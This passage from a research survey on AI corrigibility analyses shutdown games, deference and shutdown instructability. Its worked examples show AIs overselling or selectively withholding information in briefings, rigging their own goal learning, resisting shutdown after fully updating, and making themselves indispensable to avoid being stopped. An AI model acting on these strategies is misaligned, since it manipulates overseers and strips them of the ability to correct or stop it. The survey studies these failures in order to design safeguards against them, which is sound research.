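Suppose instead that the AI is certain, wrongly, that the project would be good for the overseer. It also predicts, correctly, that a fully briefed overseer would stop the project 60% of the time, and it attributes those refusals to error. It scores a full briefing at 0.4 × 10 = 4 and overselling at 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the AI could act without asking, it would, expecting 10. If it has to obey, it oversells, and the overseer actually gets −1. The AI manipulates the overseer for what it wrongly believes is the overseer's own good, not to serve a private goal.

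The AI does not have to be certain to behave this way. Let m be the probability the AI assigns to a fully briefed overseer's refusal being a mistake. Overselling turns refusals into approvals in half of all cases (five sixths of 0.6), and the AI values each of these at 10m − 10(1 − m). Its score for overselling is therefore 4 + 0.5 × (20m − 10) = 10m − 1. This exceeds the score of 4 for a full briefing when m is greater than one half, so the AI manipulates the overseer if it thinks the overseer's refusals are more likely to be wrong than right.

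The AI's opinion of the overseer matters as much as its opinion of the project. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an AI that is certain about U defers only if it believes the overseer is rational. In the example, an AI that was sure of both the project and the overseer's judgement would expect a full briefing to lead to approval, so it would have no reason to oversell the project.

Carey (2017) objects to the whole approach in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game.) Carey constructs scenarios in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes the AI's incentive to follow shutdown commands. Shutdown is most needed when the programmers have made a mistake, so a safeguard that fails because of such mistakes gives little protection. Carey suggests looking for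 systems that obey under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly, rather than that the AI's entire prior (its starting probabilities) and reward model are correct.

Designers could try to avoid overconfidence by making the AI very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that making the AI more uncertain than the evidence justifies strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it worse at choosing what to propose, so it produces less value. The loss grows with the number of actions the AI has to choose from.

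Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, examines an AI that has human welfare as its goal and treats that goal as settled. Such an AI cannot serve its goal by wiping people out, but it can still gain by making its overseers less likely to stop it, which need not harm anyone. Even if it did harm them, the loss would be small in a goal that adds up everyone's welfare. If a thousand people out of eight billion could stop the AI, removing all of their welfare would reduce the total by about one part in eight million. Clark accepts that the argument does not apply to an AI that is uncertain of its objective or expects its overseers to correct its errors, and that researchers disagree about how common settled goals would be.

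### Overseers who make mistakes

An overseer can also make mistakes. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler's decision would be weak evidence of whether something was wrong.

In the briefing example, a more confident AI tolerates fewer errors from the overseer. Suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e even after a full briefing. Deferring is then worth 4(1 − e) − 6e = 4 − 10e, so stopping the project is better if e is more than 0.4. If the AI is instead 90% sure that the project is good, acting alone is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9 − 10e, so the AI bypasses an overseer who errs more than one time in ten.

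Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the trade-off for an AI whose beliefs follow a bell curve and an overseer who errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors and shows that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the AI estimates the value of acting from a signal the overseer sends about their preferences. When the overseer is imperfectly rational, the AI leaves its off switch alone only if its estimate includes some uncertainty. The paper recommends against building such systems on machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty.

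*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who orders an action in each of many rounds. The AI can follow each order or do something else, and it uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human values. The paper proves that the best possible AI obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. With any other human, the AI eventually gains by disobeying, because a long record of imperfect orders reveals the human's values better than the latest order does. In the paper's simulations, the AI became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the correct orders.

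These results assume that the AI's model of the human is right. When the model left out something the human cared about, the AI disobeyed more than it should have. When the model included irrelevant considerations, the AI obeyed more. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving an AI a model with too many considerations rather than too few. They also propose a way to detect missing considerations. An AI that estimates values by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the human's orders most probable, should almost always agree with the first order it gets. If it doesn't, its model is probably missing something and it should obey.

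Deferring can be worthwhile even if the overseer is worse at the task than the AI. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) let an AI choose at each step between acting and asking, while an overseer chooses between trusting and checking. The overseer can intervene only if the AI asks. In one test, an AI trained to cross a grid encountered lava that was absent in training. The overseer could recognise the lava but knew nothing about the goal, and corrected the AI by picking a safe move at random. After training with penalties for accidents and small penalties for asking and checking, the pair reached the goal without touching the lava, and the intervention rate fell from about 50% to 28.2%.

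Overman and Bayati also prove that if the AI gains by switching from asking to acting at some step, the overseer does not lose by it. The proof requires that a shared function link the two players' incentives and that the overseer get no separate benefit from being asked. In a second test, on 144 tasks involving tools such as email and payment services, a language model played the overseer, so the test did not show how a person would respond. In both tests, the AI could only act or ask, and it could not choose what the overseer heard when it asked.

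### Fully updated deference

An AI that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an online article on AI alignment, describes an AI that thinks one of three goals is correct. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, and infers that the first goal is wrong, but it can't tell which of the other two is right.

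Suppose a compromise between the two remaining goals would score 3 on whichever is correct. The programmers know the correct goal and would score 6 on it if the AI shut down and let them pursue it, so the AI prefers shutdown to the compromise. But it could also avoid shutdown, watch the programmers until it knows which goal they favour, and then pursue that goal itself. If it is better at this than they are and would score 9, it prefers to resist shutdown. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to avoid shutdown from the beginning, while it is still uncertain which goal is correct.

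In the briefing example, the AI could study the overseer's past choices instead of asking. If it predicts their real wishes with error rate d, deciding for itself is worth 4 − 10d, just as deferring is worth 4 − 10e. If d is 0.05 and e is 0.1, the AI gets 3.5 by deciding and 3 by deferring. If neither the AI nor the overseer makes mistakes, both options are worth 4, and the effort of writing a briefing is enough to make the AI skip it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem as a limit of their model, in which the overseer's decision is the AI's only source of information.

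Arbital argues that designers would undermine an AI's reason for deferring if they made it believe that it can never learn the correct goal by observation. The AI defers because it expects people's behaviour to depend on the correct goal, and anything that depends on the correct goal is evidence about it. If the AI's uncertainty has no connection to human behaviour, the AI has no reason to defer. It averages over the possible goals and pursues the average as though it were a fixed goal.

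This objection is serious if the AI can see all the evidence and still be wrong about the overseer's values. If its prior instead leads it to the true values, it stops deferring only when it no longer needs correcting. According to Arbital, a prior known to do this would largely solve the alignment problem, but nobody knows how to write one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed assistance games. Its example is an AI that aims to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and would gladly learn more about it, but nothing it learns would make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

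*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general negative result. The proof covers environments in which an agent can, among other things, switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. If the agent maximises the expected total of a single reward function, no choice of that function makes it corrigible in all of these environments. The paper instead proposes giving the agent several separate objectives in strict order of priority, so that it considers its task only after satisfying the safety objectives.

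Correct values would not guarantee deference either, if deference requires the decision to be the overseer's own. Suppose the AI always knows the right answer, while the overseer errs 10% of the time even after a full briefing. A full briefing is worth 3 to the overseer, and a briefing tailored to produce the right answer, by whatever means work on this overseer, is worth 4. The AI chooses the tailored briefing, which leaves the overseer better off by 1, but the AI has in effect made the decision.

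### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the overseer knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that an AI may bypass even a perfectly rational overseer whose payoff it shares. In their example, an AI has written code to delete some files. The code is equally likely to be of a legacy or a modern type, and the overseer's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows only the type of code, and the overseer knows only the version. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

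| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, an overseer with version 1.0 expects −1 and refuses, while an overseer with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The average over all four cases is 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

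The AI bypasses the overseer here because it can't tell the overseer which type of code it has. If it could, the overseer would approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, an AI that can pass on everything it has observed can leave every decision to the overseer with no loss. They also prove that allowing a limited amount of communication can make the AI defer less.

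Giving the overseer more information can have the same effect. In an invented variation on the file example, the overseer's computer runs version 1.0, 2.0 or 2.1, each equally likely.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | −1 | −1 |
| Version 2.0 | +2 | +10 |
| Version 2.1 | +5 | −9 |

Suppose the overseer can tell version 1.0 from the other two but can't tell 2.0 from 2.1. The best plan is for the AI always to ask and for the overseer to agree unless the version is 1.0. The total over the six cases is 2 + 5 + 10 − 9 = 8. Now suppose the overseer can identify all three versions. The overseer can then do better by approving modern code only on version 2.0, which yields 10. But the overseer doesn't know which type of code the AI is asking about, so the same rule would block legacy code on version 2.1. The AI stops asking about legacy code and runs it every time, which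 yields −1 + 2 + 5 = 6. The total rises to 16, but the overseer makes half as many decisions despite being better informed.

An AI that doesn't know what its overseer has seen may also misread a decision. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI in an assistance game shuts down when it should if four conditions hold, one of which is that the AI knows what the overseer has observed.

### Learning that the AI can steer

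In the off-switch game, U is a fact that the AI can discover but not change. Many practical systems instead take their goal from what people tell them, and the AI may be able to affect what people say.

Suppose an AI will adopt either goal A, which would give it a score of 10, or goal B, which would give it 2. It finds out which by asking the overseer. A neutral question gets each answer half the time, so the AI expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. A leading question always gets the answer A, so the AI expects 10. It therefore asks the leading question, and would do so even if that lowered its score by anything up to 4.

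*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that rule this out. It describes a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that the process assigns to each reward function R, given the full history h of the AI's actions and observations.

- A process is **unriggable** if the average of the reward functions that the AI expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Otherwise it is riggable.
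- A process is **uninfluenceable** if P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The environment settles which reward function is correct, and the AI's actions affect only what it finds out about the environment.

The question about A and B is riggable, because the expected result is an even mixture of the two goals after a neutral question and A alone after a leading one. An uninfluenceable AI would treat the answer as evidence about what the overseer already wanted. It would know that the leading question always gets the answer A, so it would learn nothing from asking it. If pursuing the wrong goal is worth nothing, the best it can do after a leading question is pursue A and be right half the time, which is worth 5. It therefore prefers the neutral question, which is worth 6.

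| Question | AI that adopts the answer as its goal | AI that treats the answer as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6 | 6 |
| Leading | 10 | 5 |

A riggable process can lead an AI to accept a loss by the standards of every goal it might adopt. Armstrong and colleagues describe a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. The child knows that the mother will say banker, which is worth 10, and the father will say doctor, which is worth 1. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is correct, the child still asks her and gets 9. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can cause this kind of loss if the reward functions are suitably relabelled.

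Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an AI may still be able to manipulate an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin toss determines whether an AI plays chess as white or black, and the AI is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the AI can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The AI still has an even chance of each reward function, so the process is unriggable. But the AI makes the swap, because losing at chess is much easier than winning. Utility indifference has a similar weakness, as the earlier gamble example showed.

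Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small gridworld. Money was worth 10 if the correct career was banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 if it was doctor, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An ordinary learner gave each career equal weight until it received its first answer, which it then adopted. A second learner used whatever answer the mother would have given if the AI had gone straight to her. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct.

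| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Score by its own estimate | Actual score | Second learner's actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

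In the first case, the ordinary learner wastes steps on a question whose answer it already knows, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids a question because the answer would be unfavorable. In the third, the process is unriggable, but the learner still does badly because it chooses the more convenient parent instead of the one whose answer counts.

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by tying the goal to what people would have said under a fixed policy, as the second learner does. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an AI to pursue whatever goal its designers would have written in an envelope if they had never turned it on. The AI can write its own message and put it in the envelope, but that doesn't change what the designers would have written.

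This protection limits the overseer as well as the AI. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want to avoid rigging therefore have to settle in advance which facts determine the goal, and define terms such as "asking" precisely enough for the AI to apply them. An overseer who later changes their mind can alter the AI's goal only if the designers allowed for that kind of change.

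### When the overseer's preferences change

An uninfluenceable process needs some fact about what the overseer wants that the AI cannot alter. If the AI can change the overseer's preferences, there may be several candidates for that fact. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 model describes this situation. A standard Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. Their version adds a set Θ of cognitive states the person might be in, each with its own reward function R_θ. The AI's action a affects both the next state of the world, s′, and the person's next cognitive state, θ′, which occur together with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

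Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The case of Bob and the conspiracy theories is ambiguous. Designers then have to choose which reward function to use to score each step, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing.

| Notion of alignment | Whose values score each step | Main weakness |
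|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Rewards the AI for making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in old values, and can still reward influence |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at that point without the AI | Rules out helping the person improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
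| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, but the AI may not change how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that moment, with the AI ignoring all later steps | Some influence pays immediately, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct, such as idealised values | Designers must decide what is correct, and the AI may still lead the person away from it |
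| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, none of which may rate the AI as worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Two of these resemble common training methods. A recommender system trained on clicks scores each item by the user's reaction at the time, which is close to real-time reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a language model's responses after reading them, which is close to final reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this could help explain flattery and deception by language models, because the training rewards a response for winning over the person who rates it.

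If the AI is scored by the person's initial values, it gains nothing from values the person acquires later, but satisfying the initial values may itself change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, so the AI should encourage him. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his initial values still count. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the AI converts him back every time he loses interest.

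A myopic AI cannot benefit from slow changes such as Bob's conversion. But a myopic recommender will choose clickbait, because it raises a user's engagement immediately and damages their trust only later. A recommender that plans further ahead may avoid clickbait because of that later damage. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing how far ahead an AI plans cannot remove all incentives to influence people.

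Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, permits influence. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which requires that every set of values the person could come to have rate the AI's policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that it could not improve by one set of values without making it worse by another. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues say that when this happens, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

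Their examples are simple cases showing that each notion can fail, but they do not claim that the problem has no acceptable answer. They point out that people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. They also assume that the AI knows all the reward functions and how they change, which makes the problem easier than it would be in practice.

ParetoUD can also be too permissive. In the briefing example, suppose the AI could make the overseer value bad projects as highly as good ones, and that the rule counts both the old and the new values. Silence is worth 0 by both, and the rule forbids any policy worth less than silence by either. It therefore forbids converting the overseer so that every project continues, which is worth −2 by the old values. It permits a full briefing, which is worth 4 by both. But it also permits the selective briefing, which makes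 two thirds of bad projects look good and is worth 0 by the old values and 8 by the new ones. Any permitted policy that is better than the selective briefing by one set of values is worse by the other, so an AI that follows the rule may choose the selective briefing.

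## Requiring that the overseer can still give the right instruction

Indifference methods and assistance games both start from the AI's objective, which determines how the AI treats its overseer. Carey and Everitt instead start from the AI's behaviour and its consequences. On their account, a controllable AI must obey the overseer and also make sure that the overseer asks for a shutdown when one is needed. They call this property shutdown instructability and present it as a formal variant of corrigibility.

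### The chatbot example

Their running example is a future chatbot whose training rewards it for the time a user spends talking to it. Only some users benefit from the conversation. By steering the conversation, the chatbot can affect whether the user asks it to stop. It can also ignore the request, for instance by opening a new chat window and continuing.

In the formal version, continuing is worth +1 to half of all users and −1 to the other half, while stopping is worth 0 to everyone. Users ask for what is good for them unless the chatbot manipulates them, in which case they ask for the opposite. The chatbot then either obeys the request or inverts it.

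| Policy | User who benefits | User who doesn't | Average value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | Asks to continue, and it continues (+1) | Asks to stop, and it stops (0) | +0.5 |
| Manipulate and obey | Asks to stop, and it stops (0) | Asks to continue, and it continues (−1) | −0.5 |
| Manipulate and invert | Asks to stop, and it continues (+1) | Asks to continue, and it stops (0) | +0.5 |

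Perfect obedience produces the best result in the first row and the worst in the second. The third policy does as well as the first, although it manipulates every user and disobeys every request.

In the general model, as before, the AI takes a first action, the overseer makes a request H (0 means "stop"), and the AI takes a second action. S records whether the AI has shut down (S = 0), and U is the overseer's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. Carey and Everitt keep S separate from the AI's second action because an AI may be unable to shut down by then, for example if it has built subagents that keep running. They call a policy beneficial if the overseer's expected utility is at least 0.

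### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. The first is obedience:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The condition requires that the AI and its subagents would certainly shut down if anything at all set the request to "stop", even if that never happens in practice. If the condition covered only the stop orders that the overseer actually gives, an AI could satisfy it by making sure the overseer never gave one.

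The second condition is that the AI ensures vigilance. Let I be everything the overseer can observe when making the request, and let U with the subscript S=0 be the utility that would result if the AI shut down. The overseer is vigilant if

E[U | I] < E[U_{S=0} | I] implies H = 0.

An overseer is vigilant if they ask for a shutdown whenever their information implies that letting the AI proceed would be worse. The AI must ensure with probability 1 that the overseer is vigilant. This rules out an AI that follows every instruction after leading the overseer to give the wrong one, which obedience alone would allow. A vigilant overseer may ask for a shutdown more often than necessary, and one who always asks for it is vigilant whatever they know.

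The expected values in this formula depend on what the AI will actually do, not on what the overseer believes it will do. An overseer who trusts a misleading report can therefore fail to be vigilant even if they act sensibly on their beliefs.

An AI could satisfy both conditions and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. In the briefing example, suppose the AI first moves the organisation's records into a system that only the AI can run, so that stopping any project now costs 12. It then gives a full and honest briefing. Continuing a bad project costs 10, which is better than losing 12, so a vigilant overseer continues every project. The third condition, caution, rules this out:

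E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

Shutting the AI down must leave the overseer no worse off, on average, than the neutral level. Here it would leave them at −12.

This kind of dependence can also develop without the AI planning it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. The caution condition treats planned and unplanned dependence alike, because it concerns only how harmful a shutdown would be. The condition is also an average across situations, so an AI could meet it while making shutdown harmful in some situations, if shutdown were beneficial enough in others.

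### Why a shutdown-instructable AI is beneficial

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial. The proof divides the overseer's possible information into two groups:

1. In some cases, the information implies that letting the AI proceed would be worse than shutting it down. A vigilant overseer then asks for a shutdown and an obedient AI shuts down, so the overseer gets exactly the value of a shutdown.
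2. In all other cases, letting the AI proceed is expected to be at least as good as a shutdown, so the overseer gets at least that value.

Averaging over both groups gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and caution guarantees that the right-hand side is at least 0.

With a full briefing, for example, the bad projects fall into the first group and the good ones into the second, and the overseer gets 4. The theorem guarantees only that the overseer gets at least 0, and a cautious AI that shuts itself down immediately also meets that guarantee.

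### Good outcomes without following instructions

Constant supervision is often impractical, so some researchers would prefer an AI that acts on its overseer's values without waiting to be told. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown aligned if the AI shuts down whenever the overseer's information implies that proceeding would be worse. Vigilance requires the overseer to request shutdown under the same condition. Combined with caution, shutdown alignment also guarantees that the AI is beneficial, by the same proof.

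The manipulate-and-invert chatbot is shutdown aligned. Because its manipulation reverses every request, it can work out what each user needs and act on it. It fails to be shutdown instructable only because it is not obedient. Its users even satisfy the literal formula for vigilance, because a user who wrongly asks it to continue loses nothing when it stops anyway.

The drawback appears if the chatbot has the wrong model of its users. Carey and Everitt give an example in which the overseer has one of three preferences, and manipulation shifts their report to the next preference on the list. An AI playing an assistance game manipulates the overseer, undoes the shift and expects a utility of more than ⅔. But if the overseer is in fact immune to manipulation, the AI wrongly adjusts an accurate report and the expected utility is −⅔. An AI that doesn't manipulate and follows the report gets ⅔ with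 either kind of overseer.

Every shutdown-instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the reverse holds only under extra assumptions. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-aligned AI must ensure vigilance and obey the stop orders it actually receives if it

- does not shut down in every case,
- controls whether it shuts down,
- is cautious, and
- can never rule out that shutdown is the better option when the overseer asks for it or fails to be vigilant.

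The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. An AI that can't tell on its own when it should stop has to rely on an accurate request from the overseer. The manipulative chatbot doesn't need an accurate request because it can infer each user's needs from the inverted one. An AI that learns its overseer's values in some other way wouldn't need one either, which is the problem of fully updated deference in another form.

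### Non-obstruction

In 2020, Alexander Turner proposed that people want corrigible systems because such systems do not get in people's way, whatever those people turn out to want. He called this property non-obstruction. Michael Dennis suggested in reply that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it. Carey and Everitt formalize both ideas.

The definition of non-obstruction starts with a list of ways the overseer's values might have been different, and how the overseer would have behaved in each case. A policy is non-obstructive if, in every case, the overseer does at least as well on average with the AI running as with it shut down (E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]). For example, a user who came to dislike a chatbot would start asking it to stop, and a non-obstructive chatbot would then leave that user no worse off than if it had shut down.

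Some changes might also make the overseer pay less attention, so an AI that ensured vigilance before may not do so afterwards. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only changes that preserve vigilance, where the overseer is still vigilant wherever they were vigilant before. They prove that a policy is non-obstructive under all such changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

One direction of the proof applies the earlier proof of benefit to the changed overseer. The other shows that, for any lapse, some possible overseer would find it intolerable. Suppose the AI disobeys with probability 0.001. An overseer who would lose 100,000 from disobedience then loses 100 on average, which can exceed the AI's total benefit. If the AI would disobey only an order that the overseer never gives, the proof changes the overseer's behaviour so that they give it. The same construction works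 for rare failures of vigilance, by assigning a large loss to the cases in which the overseer should have asked for a shutdown and didn't.

Carey and Everitt use this result to justify requiring vigilance with probability 1, because under any weaker rule some overseer could lose control and be worse off as a result. The manipulate-and-invert chatbot does not meet this requirement. Suppose a user no longer cares about anything except not being overruled, and loses 1 unit of utility whenever the chatbot continues after a request to stop. The chatbot does that half the time, so this user's average utility is −0.5, compared with 0 if it shut down.

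Non-obstruction doesn't require caution, because it compares running the AI with shutting it down, however bad a shutdown has become. The AI that took over the organisation's records meets this condition, since continuing every project is worth −2 and stopping is worth −12.

### Applying the definition to the four briefings

In the original briefing example, the AI always obeys and stopping a project is always worth 0. All four briefings therefore satisfy obedience and caution, and only vigilance can distinguish between them. The last column of the table applies a stricter test, explained below, that also takes into account what the AI knows.

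| Briefing | Value of continuing, given what the overseer sees | What the overseer does | Vigilant on the overseer's information? | Vigilant on the AI's information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | −2 | Stops | Yes | Yes |
| Full, favourable | +10 | Continues | Yes | Yes |
| Selective, favourable | 0 | Continues | Yes | No |
| Overselling, favourable | −1.11 | Continues | No | No |

Unfavourable briefings cause no trouble, because they always concern bad projects and the overseer always stops those.

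Overselling fails this requirement because the overseer continues after a favourable briefing, even though continuing is then worth about −1.11. The requirement improves on a test of obedience alone, which could not distinguish overselling from a full briefing. Applying it also involves no judgement about the AI's motives or whether any particular sentence was false.

Whether the briefings pass depends on the overseer as well as the AI. If the overseer knew about the overselling policy and stopped every project, they would count as vigilant, and the same briefings would pass. Carey and Everitt accept this and describe shutdown instructability as a joint property of an AI and a particular human.

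An AI that stays silent satisfies the definition, because the overseer then stops every project. The definition forbids continuing a project when stopping is better, but it doesn't forbid letting the overseer cancel every project worth continuing.

The selective briefing also meets this requirement. After a favourable briefing, continuing is worth exactly 0, the same as stopping, so the overseer has no duty to stop. The result does not depend on this tie. The version in which three fifths of bad projects look good also passes, and there continuing is worth slightly more than stopping.

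### Information that the AI withholds

Carey and Everitt write that the main worry about manipulation in this setting is that a powerful AI will threaten, deceive, or withhold information to avoid shutdown. They say a cautious AI that ensures vigilance cannot influence the overseer in these ways. The selective briefing seems to conflict with that claim. The AI knows which projects are bad but withholds this from the overseer in two thirds of the bad cases, so twice as many projects continue as under a full briefing.

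The difficulty is clearer when each project has a 0.6 probability of being good and an uninformed overseer lets them all continue. An AI that knows which projects are bad can then avoid every stop order by saying nothing. It is obedient and cautious, and its overseer is vigilant, even though the AI is withholding information that would lead the overseer to stop 40% of its projects.

The claim is true of a narrower kind of withholding, in which the overseer continues even though the information they still have, correctly interpreted, favours stopping. Vigilance does not depend on whether the overseer should have had more information, so an AI that controls the information partly controls the definition's standard for judging the decision.

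One way to close the gap would be to evaluate the same inequality using the AI's and the overseer's combined information. The overseer would then have to ask for a stop whenever continuing is worse given that information. The selective briefing fails this test because the AI knows that the project is bad, and continuing a bad project is worth −10. Silence about projects that are good with probability 0.6 fails for the same reason. Silence in the original example still passes, since the overseer stops everything. To exclude it, the rule would also have to require the overseer to continue whenever continuing is better. Of the four briefings, only the full one meets both requirements.

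*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) defines an effective overseer as one who has causal power, epistemic access (roughly, enough knowledge of what they are overseeing), self-control and fitting intentions. If an AI always obeys its overseer but briefs them selectively, the overseer has causal power but lacks epistemic access. The paper acknowledges that its definition is vague about how much access is enough.

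The stricter test would have drawbacks. An examiner would need to know what the AI knows, whereas Carey and Everitt's definition can be tested without looking inside the system, which they consider an advantage. A capable AI may also know far more than anyone could read, so designers would have to decide which facts matter and how to present them.

The overseer's errors would also be an obstacle, as they already are under the original definition. Suppose the overseer misreads one briefing in ten. A full briefing is then worth 3, but it fails the requirement because the overseer sometimes continues a project that the briefing showed to be bad. Saying nothing passes, even though it is worth 0. A strict vigilance requirement can therefore favour an AI that tells a fallible overseer nothing.

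### Manipulation that the definition permits

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition covers only the decision about shutdown. A shutdown-instructable AI may still manipulate the overseer's mood, preferences or instructions about other matters, as long as it does enough good to make continuing worthwhile overall. In their example, an AI cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant overseer would let it continue because the benefit outweighs the harm.

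The AI may even manipulate the overseer into being vigilant. It could frighten a careless overseer into reading the reports properly, as long as its other actions made up for the distress.

The definition also leaves out intentions, so an AI that tries to deceive an alert overseer and fails can still be shutdown instructable, while one that misleads a trusting overseer by accident is not. Soares and colleagues instead require that an agent not *attempt* to manipulate its programmers, but Carey and Everitt say that formalising this directly would probably need a theory of intent. The advantage of leaving intentions out is that nobody has to assume that the AI maximises a utility function or find out what it is trying to do.

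### An algorithm that needs the overseer's values

No earlier proposal produced fully shutdown-instructable systems without strong assumptions, so Carey and Everitt propose a constrained optimisation algorithm that imposes the definition directly. It chooses the policy with the highest expected task reward, E[R], among those that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. If any such policy exists, the algorithm returns one, so its shutdown instructability follows immediately from the definition.

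In the briefing example, the task reward is 10 whenever a project continues, and q is again the share of bad projects that look good. Continuing after a favourable briefing has a non-negative value only if 4 − 6q ≥ 0, so the vigilance condition allows any q up to two thirds. The AI's reward, 4 + 6q, is highest at that limit. The algorithm therefore chooses the selective briefing over overselling, which gives the AI 8 and the overseer 0. In the theory of Bayesian persuasion, this same policy is optimal for a sender facing a rational receiver.

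Carey and Everitt themselves raise a more basic difficulty. Vigilance and caution both refer to U, the overseer's true utility function, so the algorithm needs to know U to apply these conditions. But designers who knew U could build an AI that maximised it directly, and would have much less need for instructions. Corrigibility was meant to protect people when the designers have got the utility function wrong, so a method that needs the correct function as an input is not a satisfactory solution.

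The briefing example shows how an error in U defeats the safeguard. Suppose the designers tell the AI that a bad project is worth −5 to the overseer, when it is really worth −10. The AI calculates that continuing every project is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = +1, so the vigilance condition allows the AI to make every project look good. An overseer who believes the briefings continues every project and gets −2, even though the AI has satisfied all three conditions as it understands them.

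Carey and Everitt suggest several methods that might approximate the conditions without full knowledge of U. For vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, training could teach an AI to spell out a plan's consequences, and interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, could help detect lies. For caution, designers could penalise actions with large or irreversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because the theorem requires vigilance with certainty. How close an approximation must be to be safe in practice remains an open question.

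Obedience doesn't refer to U, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power is enough for a simple machine, but it could be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network and ineffective for one that has handed its work to other agents. Ideally, the AI would stop influencing the world and return control responsibly to the user.

### What indifference methods have to assume

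The definition also clarifies what indifference methods leave unproved. Carey and Everitt show that causal indifference produces a shutdown-instructable policy under two conditions. Some obedient policy must exist, and the highest-scoring policies under causal indifference must already ensure vigilance and be cautious, at least when the penalty for ignoring a stop order is large.

The proof derives only obedience, by setting the penalty so high that every disobedient policy scores worse than an obedient one. It takes vigilance and caution directly from the assumption. Carey and Everitt call this assumption a bridging assumption because it connects the AI having no incentive to influence the overseer with the overseer giving the right instruction. The causally indifferent AI in the briefing example violates the assumption. When that AI can't stay silent, it oversells to save effort, and the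 overseer continues projects they should stop.

Utility indifference needs a longer list of assumptions:

- Every policy that is best in the cases where the overseer says "continue" ensures vigilance.
- Every such policy also leaves the AI able to obey a stop order.
- Each instruction has some chance of occurring whatever the AI does.
- Every available policy is cautious.

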